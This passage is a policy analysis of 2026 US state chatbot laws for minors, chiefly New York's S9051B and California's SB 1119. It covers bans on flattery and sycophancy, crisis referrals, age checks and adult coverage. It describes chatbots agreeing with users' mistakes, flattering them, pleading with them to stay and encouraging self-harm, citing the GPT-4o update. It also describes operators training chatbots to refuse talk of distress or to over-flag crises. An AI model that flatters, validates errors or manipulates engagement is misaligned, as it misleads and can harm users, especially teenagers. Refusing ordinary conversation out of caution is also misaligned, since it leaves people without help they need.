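*S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo from the Business Council, a New York business group, opposed the bill. It pointed out that the pronoun ban would apply to a shopping assistant that says "I found three options for you". It also said that the ban on opinions would cover an AI tutor saying "I think you did a great job on that answer", and that the bill had no exemption for educational tools. The memo criticised six of the forbidden features individually but not the flattery clause, perhaps because the comparison with safety had kept that clause narrow.

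Legislators then removed the comparison. The amended version of the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), S9051-A, turned the flattery clause into a separate ban on outputs that "engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user", whether or not anyone's safety was at stake. It also extended the clause on opinions to "prompted or unprompted" outputs. However, it dropped the pronoun ban and the right of injured people to sue, both of which the Business Council had attacked.

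The final text, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), kept both changes. It defines "AI model", "person" and "deceptive as to minors", but not flattery or sycophancy. It has no equivalent of California's "excessive", "disproportionate" or "reasonable measures".

Some supporters seem to have read the ban more narrowly than it is worded. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors*, a fact sheet from May 2026, describes enforcement by the attorney general alone, as in the amended bill, but says the ban covers features that "prioritize validation or engagement over user safety or guardrails", which is close to the original wording. It also says the sponsors wrote the bill in partnership with Attorney General Letitia James, whose office will enforce it. If her office shares this narrower reading, the law may be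 milder in practice than its wording suggests.

### The twelve features

S9051B makes it unlawful to provide an "unsafe AI companion feature" to a minor, or to a user whose age the operator has not properly checked. A design feature is unsafe if, at any point in a conversation, it does one of these things:

- (a) suggests that the chatbot is human, alive or able to feel human emotions
- (b) implies that the chatbot has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or is an authority figure
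- (c) presents an output as the chatbot's personal opinion or as an emotional appeal, even if the user asked for it
- (d) engages in flattery or sycophancy
- (e) raises the user's emotions without being asked, beyond directly answering a prompt
- (f) uses health or other personal information that the user gave more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session
- (g) deceives minors about the chatbot's mechanical, non-sentient nature
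- (h) simulates companionship or deceives minors in some other way that the attorney general identifies by regulation
- (i) endorses, promotes or facilitates suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse
- (j) encourages secrecy, isolation, or avoiding help from professionals or suitable adults
- (k) puts engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails
- (l) produces, describes or facilitates sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material

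Despite the word "companion", the law covers any generative AI system that converses in ordinary language and adapts its replies, including general assistants such as ChatGPT. The final version exempts tools for customer service, research or technical assistance, but only if they cannot respond on other topics. A program that discusses only algebra might qualify.

*New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) reports that the attorney general may seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of AI models trained on unlawfully collected data. Because the law formally regulates a "design feature", an operator could argue that it doesn't cover an accidental compliment. The phrase "at any point" weakens that argument.

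Feature (f) may reduce sycophancy more reliably than the ban on sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that chatbots agree inappropriately more often when they have a profile of the user, and a chatbot that cannot use old personal details has less of a profile to work from. California's similar rule turns off memory of past conversations by default for children under 16, and lets operators turn it on by default for 16- and 17-year-olds only with safeguards. An engineer can verify whether memory is off without anyone having to decide what counts as flattery. But a child can still describe themselves in each new conversation.

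### Does the ban on opinions discourage honest disagreement?

New York's clause on opinions restricts how a chatbot frames its statements. A chatbot may tell a student that the second paragraph of an essay contradicts the first, because that is a claim about the essay, but it may not say "I think your second paragraph is weak", even if the student asked what it thought. The clause therefore doesn't limit how firmly a chatbot may correct factual errors.

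The clause also stops a chatbot from saying "I think this is brilliant", and there is a reasonable argument for that. Common Sense Media says young people who start with schoolwork and move on to personal topics are more likely to see a chatbot's replies as advice from a trusted friend. A chatbot that never claims to have its own opinions may be less likely to gain that kind of influence.

The problem comes with questions of taste and conduct. Suppose a teenager asks whether a poem is any good, or whether they treated a friend unfairly. An honest answer to either is a judgement, and it may still be the chatbot's opinion even without the words "I think". A cautious operator might train its chatbot to list considerations and leave the verdict to the user. This would avoid flattery but also deprive the teenager of frank disagreement they may need.

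The clause could also discourage chatbots from admitting doubt. A reply such as "I think that's right, but check it" helps the reader judge how far to trust the answer. An operator that removed every "I think" to be safe might make its chatbot sound more certain than it should.

The clause probably does little to discourage disagreement about facts, but rather more to discourage disagreement about quality or behaviour. The attorney general could fix most of this problem with a regulation stating that reasoned feedback on a user's work and expressions of uncertainty are not "personal opinions".

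### One weak essay under five wordings

Suppose a 16-year-old shows a chatbot a history essay and asks whether it is good and whether the dates are right. The essay argues that the United States joined the First World War in 1915, as soon as a German submarine had sunk the liner *Lusitania*. The United States actually joined in April 1917, so the main argument fails. The writing is also repetitive. The chatbot might reply in one of three ways:

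- **Empty praise:** "What a masterpiece! Your teacher will be amazed." The reply ignores the date.
- **Kind correction:** "The opening is clear, and the *Lusitania* is a good place to start. But the United States joined in 1917, so the essay needs to explain the two-year gap."
- **Neutral agreement:** "Yes, the United States joined the war in 1915."

The table shows whether each text's wording on flattery or validation would count the reply as prohibited behaviour. No court has applied any of these texts, so the answers are predictions.

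| Wording | Empty praise | Kind correction | Neutral agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1064 (vetoed) | Probably | No | Yes, if the chatbot agreed in order to validate the student |
| SB 1119, June 2026 | Possibly | No | Probably not |
| SB 1119, enacted | Yes | No | No |
| S9051, first version | No | No | No |
| S9051B, enacted | Yes | No | Unclear |

None of the wordings on flattery forbids a chatbot from kindly correcting a student's argument. But New York's separate rule on opinions would apply if the chatbot began with "I think the argument needs work", so a student there could get the same advice only in a more impersonal form.

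The flattery clause in the first version of S9051 permits all three replies because a bad history essay doesn't endanger anyone. The June text of SB 1119 might cover the empty praise, since the student wants to hear that the essay is good. But a prosecutor would have to show that the praise mainly served engagement and was likely to substantially impair the student's decisions. Handing in a poor essay is arguably a decision, but a court might find it too trivial.

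Only AB 1064 clearly covers the chatbot's neutral agreement with the wrong date, which may harm the student more than the praise. A 16-year-old can probably tell that "masterpiece" is an exaggeration, but has little reason to doubt a plain "yes" about a date. Under California's enacted wording, an operator could train its chatbot to stop calling essays masterpieces but still let it agree that Americans entered the war in 1915.

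California's wording leaves out accuracy but still requires judgement. To decide whether praise for a student's essay is "disproportionate to the context", somebody has to decide how good the essay is and how much encouragement the student needs. A teacher might reasonably overpraise a discouraged pupil's first draft. The right amount of praise for a weak essay can't be looked up in a reference book, as the date America entered the war can.

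Comparing a chatbot's answers with each other would also partly address the worry about arbiters of fact, because it requires no official ruling on history. An investigator could open a new conversation and ask the same chatbot when the United States joined the war, without suggesting a date. If it consistently says 1917 there but 1915 to students who believe in 1915, it is giving up its better answer to suit the user. Researchers test for sycophancy in much the same way. A law based on this test would still need an exception for answers to children about Santa Claus.

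Whether New York's ban covers neutral agreement depends on what "sycophancy" means. In everyday English the word suggests fawning, so it would not cover a flat "yes" and would add little to "flattery". AI researchers use it for agreement with a user's mistakes, whatever the tone. If the law follows their usage, New York has banned the fault that developers have been trying to train out of their models.

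### Vagueness and the supporters' replies

Gluck told the Associated Press that several of New York's categories are broadly worded or undefined. She asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" and said the uncertainty could complicate enforcement (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Courts may also have to consider whether the wording is unconstitutionally vague. Even if they uphold it, an operator facing $25,000 per violation, with no definition to follow, may make its chatbot colder or more evasive than the law requires.

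Supporters mostly replied by describing the harm. At the signing, Hochul read from a letter by a California mother whose 16-year-old son had died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. Gonzalez said the law puts "real guardrails on how chatbots talk to children", LaCasse reports, and Assembly member Alex Bores, the bill's other sponsor, called it the strongest of its kind in the country. Jim Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, accused AI companies of "reckless endangerment of our children", according to Yanes. These are strong arguments for a law, but an operator cannot learn from them whether its chatbot may call a decent essay excellent.

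Operators can evade a precise list of forbidden phrases by training their models to flatter in other words, but a broad term covers those words too. This is a better argument for broad wording than the ones supporters gave. Many consumer-protection laws ban "deceptive" conduct without listing every deception, and leave regulators and courts to develop the details through cases. This works only if someone does develop the details. New York has the advantage here because its attorney general can write regulations, which could define both flattery and sycophancy. In August, California's legislators deleted a clause from SB 1119 that would have given their attorney general a similar power, so audits and lawsuits will probably determine what "disproportionate to the context" means.

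## How much sycophancy do laws about self-harm and sexual content leave untouched?

Outside California and New York, state chatbot laws mostly address suicide, sexual content and chatbots that pass for human. According to MultiState, every companion-chatbot law enacted in the first half of 2026 requires operators to tell users that they are talking to AI and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Most also limit sexual content, simulated romance and emotional manipulation for minors. The limits on manipulation vary widely, and several do not mention flattery or praise.

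### What six states require

The narrowest model is the Nebraska Legislature's *LB525* (2026). An operator that knows or is reasonably certain that a user is under 18 must disclose that the chatbot is AI, and may not award points at unpredictable intervals to increase engagement. It must take reasonable measures to prevent sexual images, encouragement of sexual conduct, and comments that sexually objectify the user. It must also take reasonable measures to prevent statements that would make a reasonable person think the chatbot is human, including ones that "simulate emotional dependence". The Idaho Legislature's *Conversational AI Safety Act* (2026) imposes almost identical duties towards minors.

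The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) goes further, requiring operators to take reasonable measures to stop a companion from making minors feel guilty when they want to end a conversation or delete an account. Operators must also prevent "a system of rewards or affirmations" meant to reinforce behaviour or keep the minor talking. One clause concerns truthfulness, but it covers only misstatements about the chatbot itself, such as its identity or training data.

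Washington and Georgia come closest to a rule on flattery. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), the House's amended version, lists eight manipulative techniques, including "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use". According to the law firm Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*, the enacted law includes the same general duty to prevent techniques that prolong an emotional relationship. The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 540* (2026) has a nearly identical clause on praise. Both bills also cover isolation, secrecy from parents and pleas not to leave. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* (2026) bars outputs that discourage a minor from disengaging, but has no clause on praise.

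None of these six texts uses the words sycophancy, flattery, validation or accuracy in its duties towards minors. Two restrict excessive praise and a third restricts affirmations. Gluck and Fryc mark Washington's law, but not Georgia's, as dealing with sycophancy, although the two clauses differ by only a few words.

The word "designed" limits both clauses. By OpenAI's account, nobody planned the flattery in the GPT-4o update. A prosecutor could respond that OpenAI chose to reward thumbs-up clicks, and that pleased users tend to stay. But it would be hard to prove that anyone designed the praise to prolong use.

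### "Extreme harms" and "manipulative features"

*Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a tracker from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, sorts most state bills into two categories. Some protect minors from "extreme harms", and in practice these bills focus on suicide, sexual content and chatbots that pose as people. Others protect minors from "manipulative features", the everyday techniques chatbots use to build attachment. Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, made a similar distinction when he said he worried about both "extreme cases" and the general effect of AI companions on adolescents' development.

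By June 23, 2026, the tracker listed 13 enacted laws, including two from 2025. Nine of the 13 were labeled "extreme harms." Public Citizen rated only Washington's law as fully covering manipulative features and Georgia's as covering some. It also lists a Tennessee law that makes it unlawful to train a chatbot to be manipulative. This unusual approach targets training, the stage at which much sycophancy arises.

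The narrower bills were also more likely to pass. Public Citizen rated 28 entries as protecting minors from extreme harms, and eight of those had become law. It rated 36 as covering manipulative features, though 12 of those let parents override the protection, and one of the 36 had become law. Governors have since signed Hawaii's narrow bill and the broader ones in California and New York, bringing the totals to nine of 28 and three of 36. These aren't true success rates, because some entries duplicate each other or merged into other bills, but the gap is large.

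The labels are also imprecise. Public Citizen puts Oregon's law under "extreme harms" despite its clauses on guilt and affirmations. *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, groups Oregon with Washington and warns companies that complying with California's SB 243 will not be enough because both states have stronger rules against manipulative engagement.

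### How the worst cases shape the duties

Legislators began with the worst cases. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) attributes the year's legislative activity to high-profile incidents and describes hearings across the country about users who had come to rely on chatbots, in some cases discussing self-harm with them. Murray's *New Colorado law limits AI chatbot interactions with kids* (2026) reports that when Colorado's governor signed HB 1263, its sponsor, Sean Camacho, said that chatbots had "encouraged suicide attempts and engaged in romantic interactions with minors". The Georgia Senate's *Majority Leader Jason Anavitarte Applauds Signing of SB 540* (2026) also leads with sexual content, romance and suicidal thoughts, although the law also restricts praise. A legislator who starts from these cases will naturally write duties to prevent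 them, and is unlikely to think of a chatbot that agrees with a child who gets a date wrong.

Some legislators recognised that the problem is wider than self-harm and sexual content. In their findings, Hawaii's legislators list "emotional reinforcement" among the manipulative features that increase engagement, and Washington's acknowledge that companion chatbots may influence users' beliefs. But both texts require accuracy only about the chatbot itself, such as whether it is human or, in Hawaii, whether it is designed to provide mental health care.

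Reporting rules direct companies' attention to crises. Oregon, Washington, Georgia and Hawaii require operators to disclose how many crisis referrals they issued in a year, but none of the four requires a test for sycophancy. The law firm Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) advises companies to make their AI notices clear and to test crisis features that may have to classify a user's intent in real time. A company could follow all this advice without checking whether its chatbot agrees with whatever a teenager says.

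Legislators also tend to remove broad clauses when they amend bills. The Georgia General Assembly's *House substitute to SB 540* (2026) covered "any other output reasonably likely to foster inappropriate emotional dependency". The enacted law omits this clause, which could have covered constant validation that fitted none of the listed techniques. The substitute also applied to any chatbot capable of sustaining a relationship, whereas the enacted law applies only to systems designed to simulate one by remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a personal dialogue. The operator of a general assistant could argue that its product does not do all three.

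The Hawaii State Legislature made a similar change. A late draft covered conversational AI services in general, but the final act covers only companions and uses the same three-part test as Georgia's. Legislators had also merged a separate bill, *HB1782 SD1* (Hawaii State Legislature, 2026), into the act. Public Citizen had rated that bill as covering manipulative features, but rated the combined bill "extreme harms". In Nebraska and Iowa, bills on manipulative features failed in the same session in which narrower bills passed.

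Colorado's law appears to have narrowed too. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026), as the House passed it, covered responses that simulate emotional dependence "or isolation from real-world supports". The Assembly's official summary of the enacted law, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), mentions only emotional dependence. The *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2026) also widened the exemption for educational tools by deleting the words "narrowly tailored".

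Washington's legislators started from concerns about suicide and still ended up with a fairly broad law, which few others have done. The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2225* (2026), as introduced, listed three manipulative techniques, and the House raised the number to eight. The House also replaced a three-part definition like Georgia's with a broader one. At the same time, possibly in exchange, the flat prohibition became a duty to take "reasonable measures".

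### Four kinds of agreement

Suppose an operator knows that each of these four users is 16:

- A boy thinks that bleach mixed with vinegar makes a safe, stronger cleaner, and the chatbot confirms it. The mixture gives off chlorine gas.
- A girl plans to leave school and live by trading shares with her savings, and the chatbot calls the plan brilliant.
- A boy decides that a friend who forgot his birthday has betrayed him, and the chatbot agrees.
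- A girl believes that her teachers hide messages to her in classroom posters, and the chatbot helps her decode them.

The table gives a prediction of whether each state's duties would reach the reply. It uses the House text for Washington.

| Reply | Nebraska and Idaho | Oregon | Washington and Georgia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms a false fact | No | No | No |
| Praises a bad plan | No | Only if the praise belongs to a "system" meant to reinforce behaviour or prolong use | Only if the praise is excessive and designed to build attachment or prolong use |
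| Endorses a grievance | No | No | Only if the chatbot also encourages isolation |
| Feeds a delusion | No | No | Only if the chatbot also encourages isolation or secrecy |

Washington defines self-harm as intentional injury, which leaves out the boy with the bleach, who could end up in hospital but doesn't intend to hurt himself. A notice that the chatbot is AI would appear in all four conversations but wouldn't correct any of the mistakes. If the boy were using a chatbot made for schoolwork, the law might not apply, because Oregon, Washington and Georgia exempt some educational products.

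The laws do cover the most dangerous kinds of agreement. Oregon's crisis protocol must prevent content that encourages suicidal thoughts in users of any age, so a chatbot may not agree with someone who says that death would be a relief. Georgia's protocol also covers content that normalises severe harm. All five states in the table require reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from telling a child that it is secretly a person, even if the child already believes it.

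Laws about self-harm and sexual content mostly don't cover a chatbot's agreement with a user before a crisis. A teenager might tell a chatbot every night for a month that nobody likes him, and the chatbot might agree every time. The crisis protocol applies only once he says something the operator's system recognises as suicidal. In Washington or Georgia, a clause on isolation might apply sooner, but only if the chatbot went beyond agreeing and encouraged him to withdraw.

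### Referrals and refusals

A crisis rule can also change how a chatbot treats people who are sad but not suicidal. In Oregon, a user who suffers an injury because an operator broke the law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Missing a suicidal message could lead to such a claim, but the law provides no similar remedy for an unnecessary hotline link. A sensible operator will therefore set its detector to react too often.

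Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 of 100,000 conversations involve suicidal thoughts, and that a detector catches 95 of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The operator would issue 95 referrals to people who need them and 1,998 to people who don't. Its annual report would show 2,093 referrals, and an official could not tell from that number whether the system worked well.

An unnecessary link does little harm, but a refusal to talk could do more. None of the six laws requires a chatbot to refuse to discuss distress, but *Controlling Companion Chatbots*, by the law firm Fisher Phillips, tells companies that Washington's law prohibits companion chatbots from discussing suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. The House text is much narrower. It requires a referral and measures against content that encourages self-harm or describes how to commit it. A company that relied on the firm's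 summary might train its chatbot to cut off a teenager who wanted to talk about a friend's suicide.

Small differences in drafting can encourage this mistake. Washington's original bill would have barred content "describing self-harm", which might have included an honest conversation about recovery. The House later limited the clause to instructions. Colorado's House text required operators to report on protocols to prevent a response "about" suicidal ideation, while Hawaii's equivalent concerns responses "promoting" it. Oregon's law offers some protection against a bare script because operators must use clinical best practice to decide how the chatbot responds when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after the referral.

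There isn't good evidence so far that these rules have made chatbots colder, partly because most of the laws don't take effect until 2027. There is better evidence that chatbots refer too few people to help. Healthier Colorado (2026), a group that campaigned for the Colorado law, cites a nationally representative study in *JAMA Network Open* of young Americans who had asked generative AI for mental health advice. More than 40% were never directed to professional help or crisis resources. Some of them presumably didn't need either, but the figure makes it hard to argue that chatbots were referring too many people before the laws.

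### The case for narrow duties

A strong argument for narrow laws is that death is irreversible, while the harm from most bad advice is not. If a legislature has time for only one chatbot bill, it should probably address suicide before flattery. Narrow duties are also often easier to enforce. An investigator can type a suicidal message and see whether a hotline number appears, but "excessive praise" is a subjective standard, as the free-market Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* points out.

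Narrow duties are also easier for companies to accept. KIVI-TV reported that a Google representative testified in favor of Idaho's bill, saying it would set consistent safety standards across the industry. But Idaho caps penalties at $500,000 per operator and does not allow private lawsuits, so the bill posed little threat to Google. Georgia's attorney general can seek up to $10,000 per knowing violation, and each day counts as a separate violation for each user affected.

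A narrow law can still be unclear. Cynthia Montoya, whose daughter Juliana Peralta died, asked Colorado's governor to veto HB 1263. Murray reported her argument that requiring only "technically feasible" measures gave companies too much deference. Healthier Colorado, which supported the law, replied that the standard depends only on whether a system can do something, whatever the cost. If courts accept that reading, the standard may be stricter than "reasonable measures".

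Legislators can also give crises priority without stopping there. Washington and Georgia each put crisis protocols and limits on manipulation into the same law. The argument from clarity applies to some broader duties more than others. Whether praise is excessive is a matter of judgement, but an investigator can test whether a chatbot pleads with a child to stay when the child says goodbye. This is about as easy to test as whether the chatbot provides a hotline number. Nebraska and Idaho have no specific clause on such pleas.

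## Which chatbot duties already protect adults?

Companion-chatbot laws reach adults in three ways. Some duties protect users of all ages. Some laws make the children's version of a chatbot the default, so adults receive it until the operator has established their age. And some laws define the chatbots they cover broadly enough to include the general assistants that most adults use. New York and California do all three, but not always in the same law.

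### Duties owed to every user

New York's Article 47 passed as part of the 2025 state budget and took effect that November 5. According to AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, an operator may not provide an "AI companion" without a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or talk of self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. The operator must also tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours while it continues.

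Article 47 protects adults and minors equally when they use a companion for personal purposes in the state. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, but the law gives users no right to sue.

*Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*, an announcement carried by Flack Broadcasting, presented the notices as a way to "interrupt extended use". The notices are the closest Article 47 comes to limiting engagement. Its definition of a companion includes asking unprompted questions about the user's emotions, but it does not prohibit those questions. New York's later law for minors, S9051B, treats them as an unsafe feature, so it changes the product for children instead of just adding a notice.

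California's SB 243 also includes duties that apply to all users. These will be nearly all that remains of the law, because SB 1119 deletes the duties that applied only to known minors. Operators must maintain and publish a protocol against suicide and self-harm content, and from July 2027 they must report their crisis referrals to the state each year. They must disclose that a chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise think it human, so OpenAI probably doesn't have to tell an adult who opens ChatGPT.

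California's crisis duty is stronger than New York's in one respect. SB 243 requires a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing certain content, whereas Article 47 covers detecting and responding to what the user says. If a chatbot agreed with a despairing adult that death would be a relief, the case against its operator would be clearer under California's law. SB 243 also allows an adult injured by a violation to sue.

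An earlier version of SB 243 would have given adults more protection than this. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025) show that the bill began with a rule requiring operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from rewarding minors at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use the product more. Legislators then extended that rule to users of every age, which is the kind of expansion that supporters of the child-safety route hope for. But before the final vote, legislators dropped the rule entirely, in the same amendment that added the duties towards known minors.

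### New York's default for users of unknown age

Section 1801 of the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) makes it unlawful to provide any of the twelve unsafe features, including flattery, to a user in New York unless the user is not a "covered minor" and the operator has used a permitted method to determine this.

Suppose a 41-year-old man in Buffalo opens a chatbot without an account, and the operator does not know his age. Until the operator finds out, its chatbot may not flatter him, offer him its personal opinions or, the next day, bring up what he said about his health. The attorney general could seek a penalty if the operator breached this duty, even though the man is an adult.

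The definition of a covered minor seems to suggest the opposite, because a user counts as one only when the operator has "actual knowledge" that the user is under 18. This excludes the man in Buffalo, but it also excludes an anonymous 12-year-old. If the first condition were the only one, an operator could comply by never asking anyone's age.

The second condition prevents this because an operator cannot meet it without making a check. The newsletter article *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) reads the law the same way and concludes that adults who want the restricted features may face age checks.

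The first condition still matters because a 16-year-old might pass an age check and later tell the operator her real age. Under the state's SAFE for Kids Act, a law on addictive social media feeds, a minor's own statement can give a company actual knowledge of their age, according to Mondaq's *AGs Fight to Keep Kids Safe*. If courts read S9051B similarly, the operator could not rely on the earlier age check after the girl told it her age.

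Read literally, the text requires an operator to determine only that a user is not a *covered* minor, meaning someone the operator actually knows to be a minor. An operator could therefore argue that an inconclusive face scan is enough. But this reading would make the check pointless, and section 1804 refers to determining a user's "minor or adult status". The attorney general could settle the question by regulation.

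### What counts as an age check

S9051B uses the age-assurance methods of the SAFE for Kids Act, whose rules take effect on January 25, 2027, a little over three weeks after S9051B does. Until then, an operator must use a reasonable method that guards against circumvention and keeps as little data as possible. The operator must offer more than one method, and at least one must either work without government ID or keep the user anonymous to the operator. The operator may take a user's word that they are under 18, but not that they are an adult.

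The permanent rules allow three kinds of check, as ZwillGen's *New York’s Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains:

- **Estimation** judges age from a physical or behavioural characteristic, for example in a selfie or voice recording.
- **Inference** draws on other verified information, such as account activity or details linked to a validated email address.
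- **Verification** uses identification or an official record.

An accredited tester must certify each age-assurance method every year. Biometric Update's *New York puts accuracy minimums for age assurance into effect* lists the largest share of minors that a method may mistake for adults: 0.1% up to age 7, 1% from 8 to 13, 2% at 14 and 15, 8% at 16 and 15% at 17. If 1,000 17-year-olds took a check that barely met the standard, 150 could receive the adult version.

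Adults mistaken for minors get the minors' version. An operator that estimates age from faces will probably pass only people who look well over 18, so most of the adults it misclassifies will be young. Older adults who stay unverified are more likely to have refused the check or never got round to it than to have failed it.

An adult can also lose the minors' version without doing anything. If the operator can infer from a long-standing account that the user is an adult, the operator may not need to ask for a selfie or even tell the user.

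EPIC's *NY SAFE for Kids Act NPRM Comments* (2025) proposed a more protective arrangement for social media, in which platforms would turn addictive feeds off for everyone and check a user's age only when the user asked to turn them on. A chatbot operator could do the same under S9051B, but the law doesn't require this, nor does it stop operators from refusing to serve anyone who hasn't passed an age check.

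The analogy with feeds is limited because people ask for personalised feeds, and will ask for chatbots that remember them, but hardly anyone asks for sycophancy. An adult who proves their age to get memory back also loses the protection against flattery, unless the operator chooses to keep it.

### California's signal from the device

California relies more on the user's phone. AB 1043, the Digital Age Assurance Act, requires an operating system to collect the user's age when someone sets up an account. When the user downloads and launches an app, the app's developer must request a signal showing which of four age brackets the user is in: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. *New York and California Age Gating Rules Go Into Effect* (Alajaji, 2026) reported in late November that the act was still due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

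The law treats a developer that receives the signal as knowing the user's age range. The California Senate Judiciary Committee notes that this holds across every version of the app and every point of access, even if the developer deliberately ignores the signal. A company therefore can't treat a 15-year-old as an adult on its website after her phone has sent it her age range.

For most adults, the signal has the opposite effect from New York's default, because their phone reports that they are 18 or over and the operator no longer has to give them the children's version. They show no ID and may never notice. As ZwillGen points out, the signal also depends on information that users supply about themselves. California therefore accepts roughly the same kind of claim, sent through the phone, that New York tells operators not to trust.

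The signal often won't be available when someone uses a chatbot in a web browser. In that case, SB 1119 requires the operator to use the standard in SB 976, California's 2024 social media law. Under this standard, an operator must have "reasonably determined that the user is not a minor" (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). The attorney general's draft rules allow facial analysis, government ID and cryptographic proofs of age, but not a user's own declaration. An adult who refuses all of these will presumably get the children's version, much like the man in Buffalo.

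SB 1119 also lets an operator skip age checks and apply the children's protections to everyone. In the enacted text, as CalMatters records it, those protections include default limits of one hour per session and two hours a day, with no push notifications and no memory of past conversations. The operator may not lift these limits until it actually knows that the user is not a child. This makes the option unattractive, because few adults who use a chatbot for work would accept a limit of two hours a day.

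If a company chose this option, though, it would apparently have to extend the flattery rule to adults whose age it knew, since proof of age unlocks only the default settings. No other provision in either state's law would protect a known adult from flattery. But the company could go back to checking ages at any time. Adults would also have to rely on public prosecutors to enforce the rule, because SB 1119 lets only children, or parents on their behalf, bring private lawsuits.

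Defaults like these are unusual. Eichen and Leong note that many other states protect minors only once the operator knows, or has reason to know, that the user is a minor. In those states, an adult whose age the operator doesn't know gets the adult version. Colorado is an exception because its 2026 law requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service.

### Which chatbots the duties cover

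The law also protects adults only when they use a product it covers, and New York's two laws are poorly matched in their coverage. Article 47 applies only to systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship, which it defines by much the same three-part test as Georgia's law. It also excludes any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. OpenAI could plausibly argue that Article 47 doesn't cover ChatGPT.

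S9051B, by contrast, covers general assistants such as ChatGPT, but it stops protecting adults once the operator has checked their age. Article 47 protects adults permanently but has a narrower definition, which S9051B expressly leaves unchanged along with the rest of the article. If OpenAI's argument succeeded, a New Yorker who proved their age to ChatGPT would lose the limits in S9051B and have no right under Article 47 even to a crisis referral.

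California avoids this problem by using SB 243's broad definition in both of its laws. If a general assistant meets that definition, the crisis protocol covers its adult users.

None of these laws gives adults much protection at work. Article 47 is limited to personal use, S9051B exempts systems that businesses use internally, and SB 1119 excludes chatbots that employers provide only to their staff. These laws don't help a manager get an honest answer when she asks the company's chatbot whether a reorganisation is wise, though she may need one as much as a teenager does.

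### What adults keep after proving their age

The table separates the duties operators owe to adults from the protections adults get only while their age is unknown. Its entries apply if the chatbot is covered by the relevant law and, in California, if the operator has chosen to check ages.

| Protection | Adult whose age the operator has established | Extra protection while age is unknown |
|---|---|---|
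| Crisis referral | Yes, in both states | California adds more detailed crisis duties |
| Notice that the chatbot is AI | New York: daily and every three hours. California: only if users might think it human | California adds periodic notices |
| Limits on flattery | None | New York: a ban. California: reasonable measures against excessive praise |
| Limits on simulated intimacy | None | Yes, in both states |
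| Limits on memory | None | Yes, in both states |
| Right to sue | California only, under SB 243 | None |

The right-hand column contains nearly all the duties on sycophancy and manipulation, and an adult has no right to remain covered by them. In the earlier example, a woman plans to post ice cream in a plain cardboard box. Once a New York operator has established that she is an adult, these laws allow its chatbot to call the plan brilliant, agree about the box and plead with her not to go to bed. If the chatbot meets Article 47's definition, the operator must remind her every three hours that she isn't talking to a human, but most of the people GPT-4o flattered in April 2025 presumably already knew they weren't.

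## Do companies apply rules for teenagers to everyone?

State law gives almost no protection from flattery to users a company knows are adults, but the company can still choose to apply the children's rules to them. It can do this by changing the model that all its users share. Or it can leave that model alone and build a teenage tier, a version of the product that only suspected minors receive. The large companies have mostly built tiers or kept minors out. However, the best-documented work on sycophancy, at OpenAI and Anthropic, covers users of every age.

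A company changes the shared model through training, for example by changing the reward signals or the instructions to raters, and the change affects every conversation. A teen tier mostly leaves the model unchanged and adds controls around it. The company estimates the user's age, then adds a system instruction, which is text the model receives before the conversation starts. The instruction might tell the model not to use romantic language. Filters scan the messages and block some of the content that the instruction fails to prevent. Ordinary software handles break reminders and time limits.

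A separate tier for teenagers works better against some faults than others. A filter can recognise an erotic story or the sentence "I'm your best friend", but it can't detect that a chatbot has agreed with a false date unless it has the correct one. An instruction not to flatter may help, but the tendency to agree comes from training. OpenAI tried new instructions on the GPT-4o update in April 2025 and still withdrew it. A law that required accuracy would therefore probably push companies to fix the shared model, while they can comply with a law about praise or romance by adding a tier.

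### When is one version cheaper than two?

Suppose a separate teenage version costs a company c dollars a year. The company has N adult users, and giving them the teenage rule would lose it v dollars per adult, because some would use the product less or leave. One rule for everyone is cheaper only if

N × v < c

In an invented example, a company has 400 million adult users, and a separate tier for teenagers would cost it $20 million a year. It should apply the teenagers' rule to everyone only if doing so loses it less than 5 cents a year per adult. For a startup with 200,000 adult users and a $500,000 tier, the threshold is $2.50. The companies with the most users therefore have the least reason to extend an unpopular rule to adults.

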